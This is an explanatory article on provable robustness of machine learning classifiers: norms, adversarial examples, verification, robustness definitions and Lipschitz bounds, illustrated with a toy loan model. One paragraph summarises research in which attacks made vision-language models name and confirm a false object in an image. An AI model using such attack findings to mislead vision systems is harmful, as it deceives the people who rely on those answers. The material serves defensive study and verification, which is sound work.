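# Robustness of machine learning models to small input changes and the assumptions behind its upper bounds

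## Small input changes and the three quantities that get an upper bound

A machine learning model is robust to small input changes if its output stays the same, or nearly the same, when its input changes slightly. Many models are not robust in this sense. An image classifier can name a different object after the brightness of each pixel shifts by a few levels, and a credit model can refuse an applicant it would have approved with slightly less debt. Testing can uncover such failures, but only a proof can rule them out. The proof usually takes the form of an upper bound, and it always rests on assumptions about the model, the data and the kind of change that might occur.

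Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes such as "cat" and "dog" or "approve" and "decline". A classifier usually has two parts. A score function turns the input into one number per class, and a decision rule picks the class with the highest number. The scores normally vary continuously with the input, but the decision jumps from one class to another. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in stability proofs, point out that a classifier with more than one possible answer therefore can't have a bounded rate of change, so the analysis has to use the score function instead. The prediction stays the same as long as the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, stays positive.

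Consider a lender that looks at two inputs, income x₁ and debt x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

F(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.4

and the lender approves if F is above 0. The function max(0, z), which practitioners call a ReLU, is the standard building block of neural networks, so F is a neural network with two hidden units, small enough to work through by hand. An applicant at (0.8, 0.3) scores 2·0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5. With only two classes a single score is enough. "Decline" acts as a rival whose score is always 0, and the applicant's margin is 0.5.

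The margin of 0.5 is a distance in score, so it doesn't by itself show how far this applicant's income and debt can move before the decision changes. How far they can move also matters for treating similar applicants alike. A second applicant with slightly different figures is equivalent to a small change of input, so a proof that no small change flips the decision also proves that both applicants get the same decision.

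### Measuring the size of a change

The literature mostly measures the size of an input change with one of three norms, each of which turns a list of changes into one number. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest single absolute change. If the applicant's income falls by 0.04 and debt rises by 0.03, the size of the change is 0.07 in ℓ1, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.04 in ℓ∞.

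A norm and a radius ε, the largest change considered, determine the perturbation set, which contains every changed version of an input x that the requirement covers. These are all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. For an input with two features, *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of provable robustness, shows the set as a diamond for ℓ1, a circle for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞. For the loan applicant and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the square runs from 0.75 to 0.85 in income and from 0.25 to 0.35 in debt.

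Radii in different norms are not comparable, and the mismatch grows with the number of input values. Image researchers often use an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, which lets every pixel value move by up to four of the 255 steps between black and white. On a small image of 784 pixels, that permits a change of up to 0.44 in ℓ2 and 12.3 in ℓ1. A claim of "robustness at radius 0.1" can't be interpreted without the norm and the scale of the inputs.

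### How the problem arose

In early work on spam filters, two research groups had shown by 2004 that small edits could get messages past simple linear filters, according to a catalogue of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The subject took its present form in 2013, when two other groups independently turned the search for a damaging change into an optimisation problem.

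One of them came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) studied detectors that flag a file when its score exceeds a threshold, and searched for the lowest-scoring file within a maximum distance of the original. The main target was a detector that counted keywords to identify malicious PDF files. Deleting parts of a PDF tends to break it, while adding parts is easy, so the attack allowed only additions. A perturbation set should reflect the changes that can actually happen to an input, and need not be a ball around it. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time.

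Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong class, and for every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise is far less harmful. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made handwritten digits barely readable, while optimised changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Good performance under random noise is therefore very weak evidence about the worst case.

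Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much a network can amplify a small change to its input. Each layer has a largest factor by which it could amplify a change, and multiplying these factors gives a bound for the whole network. For the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, then the leading image network, the factors ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 793,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation layers. The actual amplification may never come near this bound. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small one guarantees that they don't. Much of the later work on provable robustness amounts to making the bound small enough to be useful.

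Newer models still have this weakness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports near-zero performance under attack for language models that accept images and had no robust training.

### Three upper bounds

In robustness research, "upper bound" can mean a limit on any of three quantities, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

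A bound on a single model's *sensitivity* is a number L such that the score never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The smallest such number is the model's Lipschitz constant. Together with the margin, which is the gap between the score and the decision threshold, L gives a guarantee for an individual input. If the score starts 0.5 above the threshold, the input must move by at least 0.5/L before the score can reach the threshold. An upper bound on sensitivity therefore gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of decision, and this reversal often causes confusion.

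*Robust error* is the probability, over the inputs a model will receive, that the model misclassifies an input or would misclassify it after some change within the radius. An upper bound of 30% means that the model classifies at least 70% of inputs correctly and would still do so after any such change. These bounds usually start from proofs for individual test inputs, with every unproved input counted as an error. Extending them from the test set to future inputs requires a separate statistical argument.

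Each successful attack exposes an error, so the share of attacks that succeed gives a lower bound on robust error, and the true error may be much higher. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, has a similar limitation. It fits the model to the most damaging changes that an attack can find during training. Brau and colleagues observe that this search is only approximate, so the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Reducing that bound does not necessarily reduce the worst-case loss.

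A bound on *achievable robustness* concerns the task and holds for every possible model. Suppose two applicants lie within 2ε of each other, and one would repay while the other would default. The point halfway between them belongs to both perturbation sets. A classifier can give only one answer there, so it can't be correct and stable for both applicants. NIST notes that impossibility results limiting widely used mitigations have begun to appear. By contrast, *VanillaBench* (2026) compares current robust and ordinary image classifiers. It reports that the ten most robust models in each of its tracks lose 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points of ordinary accuracy relative to the median standard model. This loss was measured under today's training methods, and the result doesn't rule out a better method that would reduce it.

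Upper bounds on sensitivity and robust error support a guarantee, and smaller bounds are better. An upper bound on achievable robustness limits how much robustness anyone can guarantee, so a smaller bound is worse.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Suppose a tester tries the loan model at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. Cutting the applicant's income by 0.15 leaves a score of 0.3. Raising debt by 0.15 instead leaves 0.05. Both attacks fail, so the model looks robust. But making both changes at once gives −0.1, and the lender declines the loan.

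Any careful tester would have tried the combination when there were only two inputs, but nobody can try every combination of thousands of pixels, and a search can stall for reasons unrelated to robustness. Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem early on. Neural networks seemed to resist their attack much better than other detectors did, but the networks' score was nearly flat around many malicious files, so a search that followed the slope of the score had little to guide it. The search began to succeed when they added a term that pulled it towards legitimate files.

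The pattern has repeated since then. NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones, and one study circumvented 13 of them. Even in a well-designed test, the measured accuracy depends on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for classifiers of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. On the same 1,000 images, one classifier keeps 48.4% accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a stronger suite, so the weaker attack overstates its robustness by at least six percentage points.

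*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) tests attacks meant to make vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, report a chosen false scene. In 38% of image trials at radius 4/255, a better attack made the model name the false object, confirm that it was present and deny that the real one was, although such models had seemed to withstand these attempts at radii up to 4/255. An older method adapted to the same goal never succeeded at any radius tested, up to 16/255.

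A bound covers the whole perturbation set at once. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the loan applicant's perturbation set is a square in which income exceeds debt by at least 0.4 and the two add up to at most 1.2. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the lender approves all of the infinitely many applicants in the square. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) states the general rule that if a lower bound on the margin over the perturbation set is positive, no attack within the set succeeds. Such a bound gives a certificate, which is a proof for one model and one input that no change within the radius alters the prediction.

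The proof shows that the nearest input that changes the decision for this applicant is more than 0.05 away in ℓ∞ distance, and the attack shows that it is at most 0.15 away. Li and colleagues likewise describe attacks as generally overestimating a model's robustness and proofs as underestimating it.

### Sound and complete methods

At radius 0.1, income exceeds debt by at least 0.3 and their sum is at most 1.3, so the same calculation gives a score of at least 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. This bound is negative, so it provides no certificate, even though every applicant in the larger square scores at least 0.1. The bound is too low because the calculation combines the smallest gap, at (0.7, 0.4), with the largest sum, at (0.9, 0.4), and no applicant is at both points.

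This method is *sound*, meaning it never certifies an input that is not robust, but it is not *complete*. A complete method, given enough time, either proves robustness or produces a counterexample, an input in the perturbation set that gets a different answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey from the field of formal verification, describes soundness as preventing missed violations and completeness as preventing false alarms. A guarantee requires soundness, but a method that never certifies anything is also sound. To be useful, a sound method must also certify inputs often enough.

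Getting both properties takes a lot of computation. For ReLU networks the exact question is NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues call the resulting trade-off between scale and tightness the main obstacle in the field. Most methods for large networks therefore solve an easier problem whose answer, like that of the loan calculation, may understate robustness but never overstates it. As a result, they leave some robust inputs without a certificate.

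In practice, a verification tool can therefore return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual contest scores these results. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply the evidence, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network.

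## Stating the robustness requirement

A verification tool checks whatever requirement its user writes down, so a correct proof is of little use if that requirement is wrong. Researchers use "robust" for several requirements, and a model can meet some while badly failing others. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to decide which inputs it covers, what counts as a failure, whether all small changes must be harmless or only most of them, and how to measure the size of a change.

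### Robustness at a single input

In the basic definition, a classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The loan applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.3 loses approval when income falls by 0.125 and debt rises by 0.125, and no smaller ℓ∞ change has that effect. The model is therefore ε-robust at this applicant for every ε below 0.125.

This definition doesn't include the true answer. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the model is wrong about x, it stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. The definition has to leave out the true answer when the model is in use, because the lender doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay. A requirement that predictions also be correct has to refer to a population of inputs whose true answers someone can find out.

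### Robust error over a population

Let X be a random input from that population and Y its true class. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the probability that f(X) = Y and f is ε-robust at X. Robust error is one minus this probability. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

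Boundary error is the probability that the model classifies X correctly but changes its prediction somewhere within ε of X. The equation holds because a wrong prediction at X counts as an error without any change to the input. If the prediction at X is right, an error requires some x′ within ε that gets a different prediction. These two cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up to the robust error. Robust error is therefore never lower than ordinary error, and the two are equal when ε is zero.

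Suppose a lender tests a larger model on 1,000 past applicants. The model misjudges 80 of them. Of the 920 it judges correctly, 150 lie within ε of a change of decision. Ordinary error is then 8%, boundary error 15% and robust error 23%. The lender usually can't observe the 150 directly. If attacks flip the decision for 120 of the 920, and certificates prove that no change within ε can flip it for another 700, then between 120 and 220 lie within ε of a change, and robust error on this sample is between 20% and 30%. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that attack results alone may not rank models correctly by robustness.

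Reducing one part of robust error can increase the other. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that gets every input right has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of an interval with the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time but never changes its answer, so its robust error is 50%, lower than that of the classifier that gets every input right.

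### What counts as a failure

The perfect classifier does so badly because robust error compares the prediction at the changed input with the true class of the *original* input. In this example the true class changes too, and the classifier is right on both inputs. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare the prediction at the changed input with. Here c(x) is the true class of x.

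| Definition | x′ counts as a failure if | What must hold for x′ to be a real mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | f is right about x, and x and x′ have the same true class |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | x and x′ have the same true class |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Nothing further, but x′ must have a known true class |

ε-robustness at a single input is the prediction-change definition, and robust error as defined above is the corrupted-instance one. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* describes the underlying difference well: the 2019 paper contrasts a model's fidelity to the truth with the sensitivity of its output to corrupted inputs.

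To see how much the definitions can differ, Diochnos and colleagues studied a very simple kind of model. Each input is a set of yes/no features, with all combinations equally likely, and the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ (the Hamming distance). Both the true rule and the model are monotone conjunctions, which answer "yes" only if every feature on a list is present. They asked how many features an attacker must flip, on average, to cause a failure, given the length of the model's list, |f|, and the length of the true list, |c|.

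Under the prediction-change definition, robustness is |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|). A random input lacks about half the features on the model's list, and the attacker has to supply all the missing ones to turn a "no" into a "yes". Under the corrupted-instance definition, robustness also grows with |f| and lies between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2. Under the error-region definition, it depends on the length of the shorter of the model's list and the true list, and lies between a sixteenth of that length and that length plus one. If the model matches the truth exactly, error-region robustness is infinite because there is no mistake to find.

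The experiments used 100 features and a learning algorithm that starts with all 100 on its list, then deletes any feature that a positive example lacks. When the true list had 20 or more features, at most about one input in a million was positive, and the 7,232 training examples almost never included one. The model therefore kept its full list and answered "no" to almost every input. Its robustness was about 50 flips under the first two definitions. Under the error-region definition, it was about 10 flips when the true list had 20 features, because an attacker could add the ten or so missing features on the true list, which made "yes" the right answer while the model still answered "no".

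For true lists of up to eight features, the algorithm found the exact rule, so error-region robustness was infinite, while the prediction-change formula gives at most about four flips. Under two of the definitions, a nearly constant model thus counts as very robust and a perfect one as fragile. The gap depends on the learning algorithm, though. With a second algorithm, which kept its lists to eight features or fewer, the three figures were nearly equal for true lists of 20 features or more.

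Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. It comes closest to what users want, but it requires the true class of every changed input, which hardly anyone has. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls the error-region definition "exact-in-the-ball" robustness and reports that the corrupted-instance version, "constant-in-the-ball", is the most widely used. The two definitions agree whenever no permitted change alters the true class, which *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) describes as a common assumption. A practical requirement can therefore use robust error, provided it states this assumption and someone checks that it holds for the chosen radius.

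### Local and global robustness

All these requirements are local, because they cover only the neighbourhoods of particular inputs. A model with high robust accuracy can still behave erratically in regions where the test data are sparse. A global requirement covers every pair of nearby inputs in a stated region. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar road conditions should lead to similar control actions across the whole operating range.

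On a connected input space, such as all incomes and debts from 0 to 1, only a constant classifier can meet the global requirement that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class. A chain of steps no longer than ε joins any two inputs in such a space, so if no step changes the class, all inputs have the same class. In the loan model, a chain of 0.05 steps leads from the approved applicant at (0.8, 0.3) to a declined one at (0.3, 0.8), and the decision changes between (0.7, 0.4) and (0.65, 0.45). The same argument applies to yes/no features if ε is large enough to allow one feature to change. The argument doesn't rule out robustness at every input that actually occurs, because real data may form clusters more than ε apart.

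One way to avoid this problem is to limit how much the scores can change and let the classes change freely. Fukuda and colleagues call a network (ε, δ)-globally robust on a region if any two inputs within ε of each other receive scores that differ by at most δ. For the loan model, ε = 0.05 gives δ = 0.2. The applicants on either side of the change score 0.1 and −0.1, so their scores differ by exactly the allowed amount, but they still get opposite decisions. The bound guarantees the same decision only for applicants who score more than 0.2 away from the threshold.

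A classifier can also abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an output ⊥, meaning "no reliable answer", and requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class unless at least one gets ⊥. A model meets this requirement if it answers only where it is ε/2-robust. If two inputs within ε of each other both get answers, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so all three have the same class. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes that this construction works for any classifier, given a region in which its predictions are stable, but can't be used to verify an existing model that has no option to abstain. A model that always abstains also meets the requirement, so there must be a limit on how often it may abstain.

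The third option is to require stability only where the model is confident. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) compares two versions. The asymmetric version requires every input within ε of x to get the same class as x if the model's confidence at x exceeds a threshold τ. The symmetric version requires this only if the confidence exceeds τ at both inputs. Suppose a model is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and altering a few pixels makes it classify the image as a cat with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one.

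The weaker, symmetric version makes sense only if the system rejects answers below the threshold or sends them to a person. Confidence is the model's own output, so a model that never exceeds the threshold satisfies both versions even though it is useless. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) computes the threshold by searching for the lowest confidence level at which the model is globally robust.

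Global guarantees take more computation to prove than local ones because the proof must cover two varying inputs passing through the network at once. Athavale and colleagues report that local tools handle thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for confidence-based global robustness handled 15 neurons. Their own tool handles layers of 500 neurons and inputs with up to 561 values, which is small compared with modern image models. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of "global" robustness, and some researchers use the term for an average over the data, which gives no guarantee for arbitrary pairs of inputs.

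### Most changes instead of all

An input fails the requirements so far if a single harmful change exists, however unlikely. Probabilistic robustness allows a small share of harmful changes. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) studies a version in which an input passes if the model classifies it correctly and a random change alters the prediction with probability at most κ. The tolerance κ must be below 1/2, since otherwise the model could predict two classes on half of the neighbourhood each, and both would count as stable.

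This relaxation can preserve much more accuracy. Zhang and Sun cite an accuracy loss of about 5% for probabilistic training with κ = 0.1 and of 35% for training with worst-case guarantees, though the two figures come from different studies. The relaxation also suits risks such as sensor noise, where nobody is searching for the harmful change. They point out that aviation rules likewise keep the probability of a safety violation below a nonzero limit. The guarantee is weak against a capable attacker, who will seek out the few harmful changes that the tolerance permits.

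The result also depends on which random changes the assessor assumes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested an image classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, counting only images that it had classified correctly. Under uniform random noise, 99.30% of the predictions stayed the same, but only 6.33% did under a ten-step search for the worst change. A claim of "99% robustness" therefore can't be interpreted without the noise distribution.

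Since that distribution is rarely known, Wang and colleagues propose taking the lowest score over a set of distributions. In theory, this score lies between the worst-case score and the score for any one distribution in the set. In practice, they have to search for the worst distribution and may not find it. Allowing noise to depend on the image should never raise the lowest score, because noise that doesn't depend on it is still allowed. Yet the worst image-dependent noise they found left 95.01% of predictions unchanged, while the worst image-independent noise left 91.10%. Their estimates are therefore not lower bounds, though they are more cautious than a test with uniform noise.

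Even a sound probability for the model doesn't establish how safe the whole system is. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) discusses the difficulty of turning model-level results into claims about a system.

### Choosing the distance and the radius

A good perturbation set contains every change that should not affect the answer, and no others. For images, sets defined by a norm do this only roughly. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by 19 in ℓ2. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch recognisable. Any ℓ2 ball around the photograph that includes all noise of that size therefore also includes the pineapple image.

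If the radius is too large, a valid robustness proof guarantees wrong answers on some inputs. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At this radius a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which leaves little of the original contrast. They edited digits by hand within the radius to make them look like other digits. The model agreed with human labellers on only 12% of these images. The proof was correct for the inputs it covered, so on those the model kept giving the original answer even where people now saw a different digit. Hand editing changed the human label in 88% of attempts at a radius of 0.4, compared with 26% at 0.3.

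A smaller radius avoids some of these errors but also excludes more harmless changes. For example, rotating a digit by six degrees doesn't turn it into another digit, but in an image 28 pixels wide, it moves a point ten pixels from the centre by about one pixel. Where a stroke has a sharp edge, some pixels go from black to white, an ℓ∞ change of 1, so any useful ℓ∞ ball excludes the rotated image. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this problem has no easy general solution. A distance that always placed inputs of the same class closer than inputs of other classes would already solve the classification task, because a program could copy the label of the nearest known example.

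For known kinds of change, the perturbation set can instead list the permitted settings of a transformation. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) does this for shifts, blur, brightness, contrast and gamma correction, but doesn't test rotation. It certifies a version of the classifier that averages its predictions over random transformations. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified robust accuracy was 49% for shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction and 68% for contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4. When the two were combined, it was 9%, even with smaller ranges of up to 25 pixels and contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2. Certifying robustness to each transformation separately therefore doesn't certify robustness to their combination.

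In tabular data, the columns have different units, so what a radius means depends on how each column is scaled. If the lender's income scale runs from 0 to 200,000 dollars and its debt scale from 0 to 50,000, a radius of 0.05 permits changes of 10,000 dollars in income and 2,500 in debt. Some columns can't change at all, some take only whole numbers, and some depend on each other. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives separate definitions of local robustness with and without constraints on the inputs. A proof that includes impossible applicants is still sound, but it may fail only because of them, and if it leaves out possible applicants, the guarantee doesn't cover them. When the aim is to treat similar people alike, the distance must also reflect which differences between people matter for the decision.

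Text can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so a robustness requirement usually limits the number of edited characters or words, or lists the permitted replacements. The number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence and a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. A list of approved synonyms comes closer to preserving the meaning, but the guarantee then covers only the replacements on that list. Measuring distance between the vectors that represent words inside a model doesn't solve this problem either, because most vectors near a given word's vector don't correspond to any word.

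### What a complete requirement states

A requirement that someone else can check has to specify:

- the output that must stay stable, whether a class or a score within a tolerance δ, and how abstentions and low-confidence answers count;
- the inputs it covers, whether one input, a population or every pair in a stated region;
- the perturbation set, including the distance, the scale of each feature, the radius and any constraints on valid inputs;
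- the answer against which to compare the prediction at a changed input, and the evidence that permitted changes preserve the true class;
- whether all changes must be harmless or a share κ may fail, and under which noise distribution;
- the level to reach, such as a maximum robust error.

The lender's requirement could be that robust error is at most 10% among future applicants from the population that supplied the test data. Income and debt may each change by up to 0.05 at the same time, on the scales above, but both values must stay between 0 and 1. No such change may alter the decision, and a referral to a loan officer counts as an error. The lender assumes that changes of this size don't affect whether an applicant repays, and tests that assumption on past loans.

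## Bounding a model's sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant

Checking a requirement like the lender's means proving, for each test applicant, that no permitted change alters the decision. The proof that takes the least computation needs only two numbers, the applicant's margin and an upper bound L on how fast the scores can change. One run of the model gives the margin, but a good L is much harder to find. For ordinary trained networks, the quick bounds are usually too large to be useful and the exact value takes too long to compute, so the best results come from networks designed to have a small L.

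### From a margin to a certified radius

When a model outputs a single score F, as the loan model does, the input has to move by at least |F(x)|/L before the decision can change. This distance is therefore the certified radius.

With several classes, F(x) is a list of scores, and L limits how far the whole list can move: ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖_p ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖_p. Let y be the predicted class and j any rival. The gap F_y − F_j is the product of the score list with a vector e that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, states that |e·v| ≤ ‖e‖_q·‖v‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Here ‖e‖_q = 2^(1/q), so an input change δ moves the gap by at most 2^(1/q)·L·‖δ‖_p. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

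‖δ‖_p < margin / (2^(1/q)·L).

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the result in this form in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The factor 2^(1/q) measures how much the predicted class's score can fall while a rival's rises. In ℓ∞ each score can move by L·‖δ‖, so the factor is 2. In ℓ2 they can't both move that far, and the factor is √2. In ℓ1 it is 1.

A single binary score does not need this factor. If the lender treated F and the constant 0 as two class scores and applied the general formula in ℓ2, the radius would shrink unnecessarily by a factor of √2, because the second score is constant. With many classes, it is also tighter to bound the Lipschitz constant of each gap F_y − F_j directly, divide each gap by its constant, and take the smallest result.

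### What the certificate assumes

L must be at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. If it is smaller, the method can certify inputs that aren't robust, whereas an overestimate only shrinks the certified radius. This rules out a value measured on samples, which may be too small. Even power iteration, the standard way to compute a layer's norm, approaches the norm from below, so its result may also be too small.

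The norm used for L must also match the norm of the perturbation set. Converting between norms is possible but can greatly shrink the radius the bound covers. If each of d input values can change by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change can reach √d·ε, so an ℓ2 radius r covers an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. This divides the radius by about 1.4 for two loan features and by about 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. Any rescaling of the inputs before they enter the network counts as a layer, so L must include its factor.

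Finally, L must hold along the whole straight line from x to x′. In the loan model, both ReLUs output 0 for an applicant at (0.3, 0.4) and for everyone nearby, so the score there is flat at −0.4 and the constant for that region is 0. This constant gives no guarantee beyond the line where income equals debt, which is 0.07 away in ℓ2. The lender approves the applicant at (0.8, 0.3), on the other side of that line, even though dividing 0.4 by 0 would suggest that no change could win approval.

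### Multiplying the layers

The simplest valid L is the product of the layers' largest amplification factors, which Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet. In ℓ2, the factor of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. In ℓ∞, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A ReLU has a factor of 1.

The loan model's first layer has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) and stretches every vector by √2. The second layer has weights (2, −1), a vector of length √5. The product is √10, about 3.16, so the applicant with a score of 0.5 has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5/√10, or 0.158. No method could certify a larger radius for this applicant, because an applicant at (0.75, 0.45) lies exactly that far away and scores 0, which the lender declines. The certificate therefore covers only changes strictly smaller than the radius.

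In ℓ∞ the product is less accurate. The largest row sums are 2 and 3, so the product is 6 and the radius is 0.083. But when both ReLUs are on, the score is x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.6, which changes by at most 4 times the ℓ∞ change in the input, and the other three on/off patterns give 4, 2 and 0. The true constant is therefore 4 and the radius is 0.125, the exact distance at which this applicant loses approval. The product is too large because it combines changes that can't happen together. The first hidden value, x₁ − x₂, falls fastest when income falls and debt rises, while the second, x₁ + x₂ − 1, rises fastest when both rise. Converting the ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ gives 0.112, which is larger than the 0.083 from the ℓ∞ product.

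The ℓ2 product is exact because the rows of the first layer have equal length and are at right angles. Such a layer rotates its input, here by 45 degrees, and stretches all directions equally, including the one to which the next layer is most sensitive. Without this property, the product can be far too large even when the function is the same. For example, multiplying the first hidden unit's weights by 10 and cutting its output weight from 2 to 0.2 leaves every applicant's score unchanged, but the layer norms become 14.1 and 1.02, and the certified radius drops from 0.158 to 0.035.

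Depth makes the bound even larger. Luo and colleagues put the constant of GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, at about 1.13, so twelve GELU layers multiply the bound by 4.3. They also correct the constants of sigmoid and softmax from 1, the value used in earlier papers, to 1/4 and 1/2. A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch, so its bound is 1 plus the branch's constant. If every branch has a constant of 1, fifty such blocks give a bound of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

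*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) reduced the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants by comparing the directions in which neighbouring layers stretch most. If those directions were random and independent in very wide layers, the product would be too large by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers. In a trained network they aren't independent, so dividing by π would not give a valid bound.

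### Tighter bounds and exact values

Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, can bound several layers together. Luo and colleagues describe a 2019 method of this kind called LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer, let two inputs differ by Δ, let the hidden values differ by v before the ReLUs and by h after them, and let w be the output weights. The slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so hᵢ(vᵢ − hᵢ) ≥ 0 for every hidden unit i. LipSDP looks for non-negative weights Tᵢ and the smallest t such that

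(w·h)² + 2·ΣTᵢhᵢ(vᵢ − hᵢ) ≤ t·‖Δ‖²

for all Δ and h. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the output change w·h is at most √t·‖Δ‖, and L = √t is a valid bound.

For the loan model, setting both weights to 5 proves the inequality with t = 10. Since (w·h)² ≤ 5‖h‖², the left side is at most 10h·v − 5‖h‖². This is at most 5‖v‖², which equals 10‖Δ‖². The bound is again √10, and it stays √10 for the rescaled network because the first unit's weight can be reduced to compensate. This more accurate bound takes much more computation than a product of norms, which limits the method to smaller networks.

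Bounding the slope only near the input in question can also give a smaller L. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived certificates for individual inputs this way in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. One picks a ball of radius R around x, bounds the Lipschitz constant L_R of the score gap inside it, and certifies the smaller of R and gap/L_R, so that the line from x to x′ stays inside the ball, where the bound holds. One can try several values of R and keep the largest certified radius.

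Luo and colleagues also describe Fast-Lip, a method for ReLU networks that finds L_R by sorting the hidden units into those that are always on in the ball, always off, or undetermined. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.3) and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, the first unit is always on. The second unit's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so it is undetermined. The slope of the score is then between 1 and 2 in income and between −3 and −2 in debt. Adding the largest absolute slope for each feature gives 2 + 3 = 5, and the certified radius is 0.1. This is larger than the 0.083 from the layer product but smaller than the true 0.125, because no single on/off pattern has both of these slopes. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, change the network by replacing the undetermined ReLUs that add most to the bound with linear functions.

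A local constant can give a larger certified radius than even the exact global constant, which depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. An applicant at (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.4 in a region where only the first ReLU is on and the ℓ2 slope is 2.83. The local constant gives a certified radius of 0.141, the exact distance to the threshold, while the global constant gives only 0.126.

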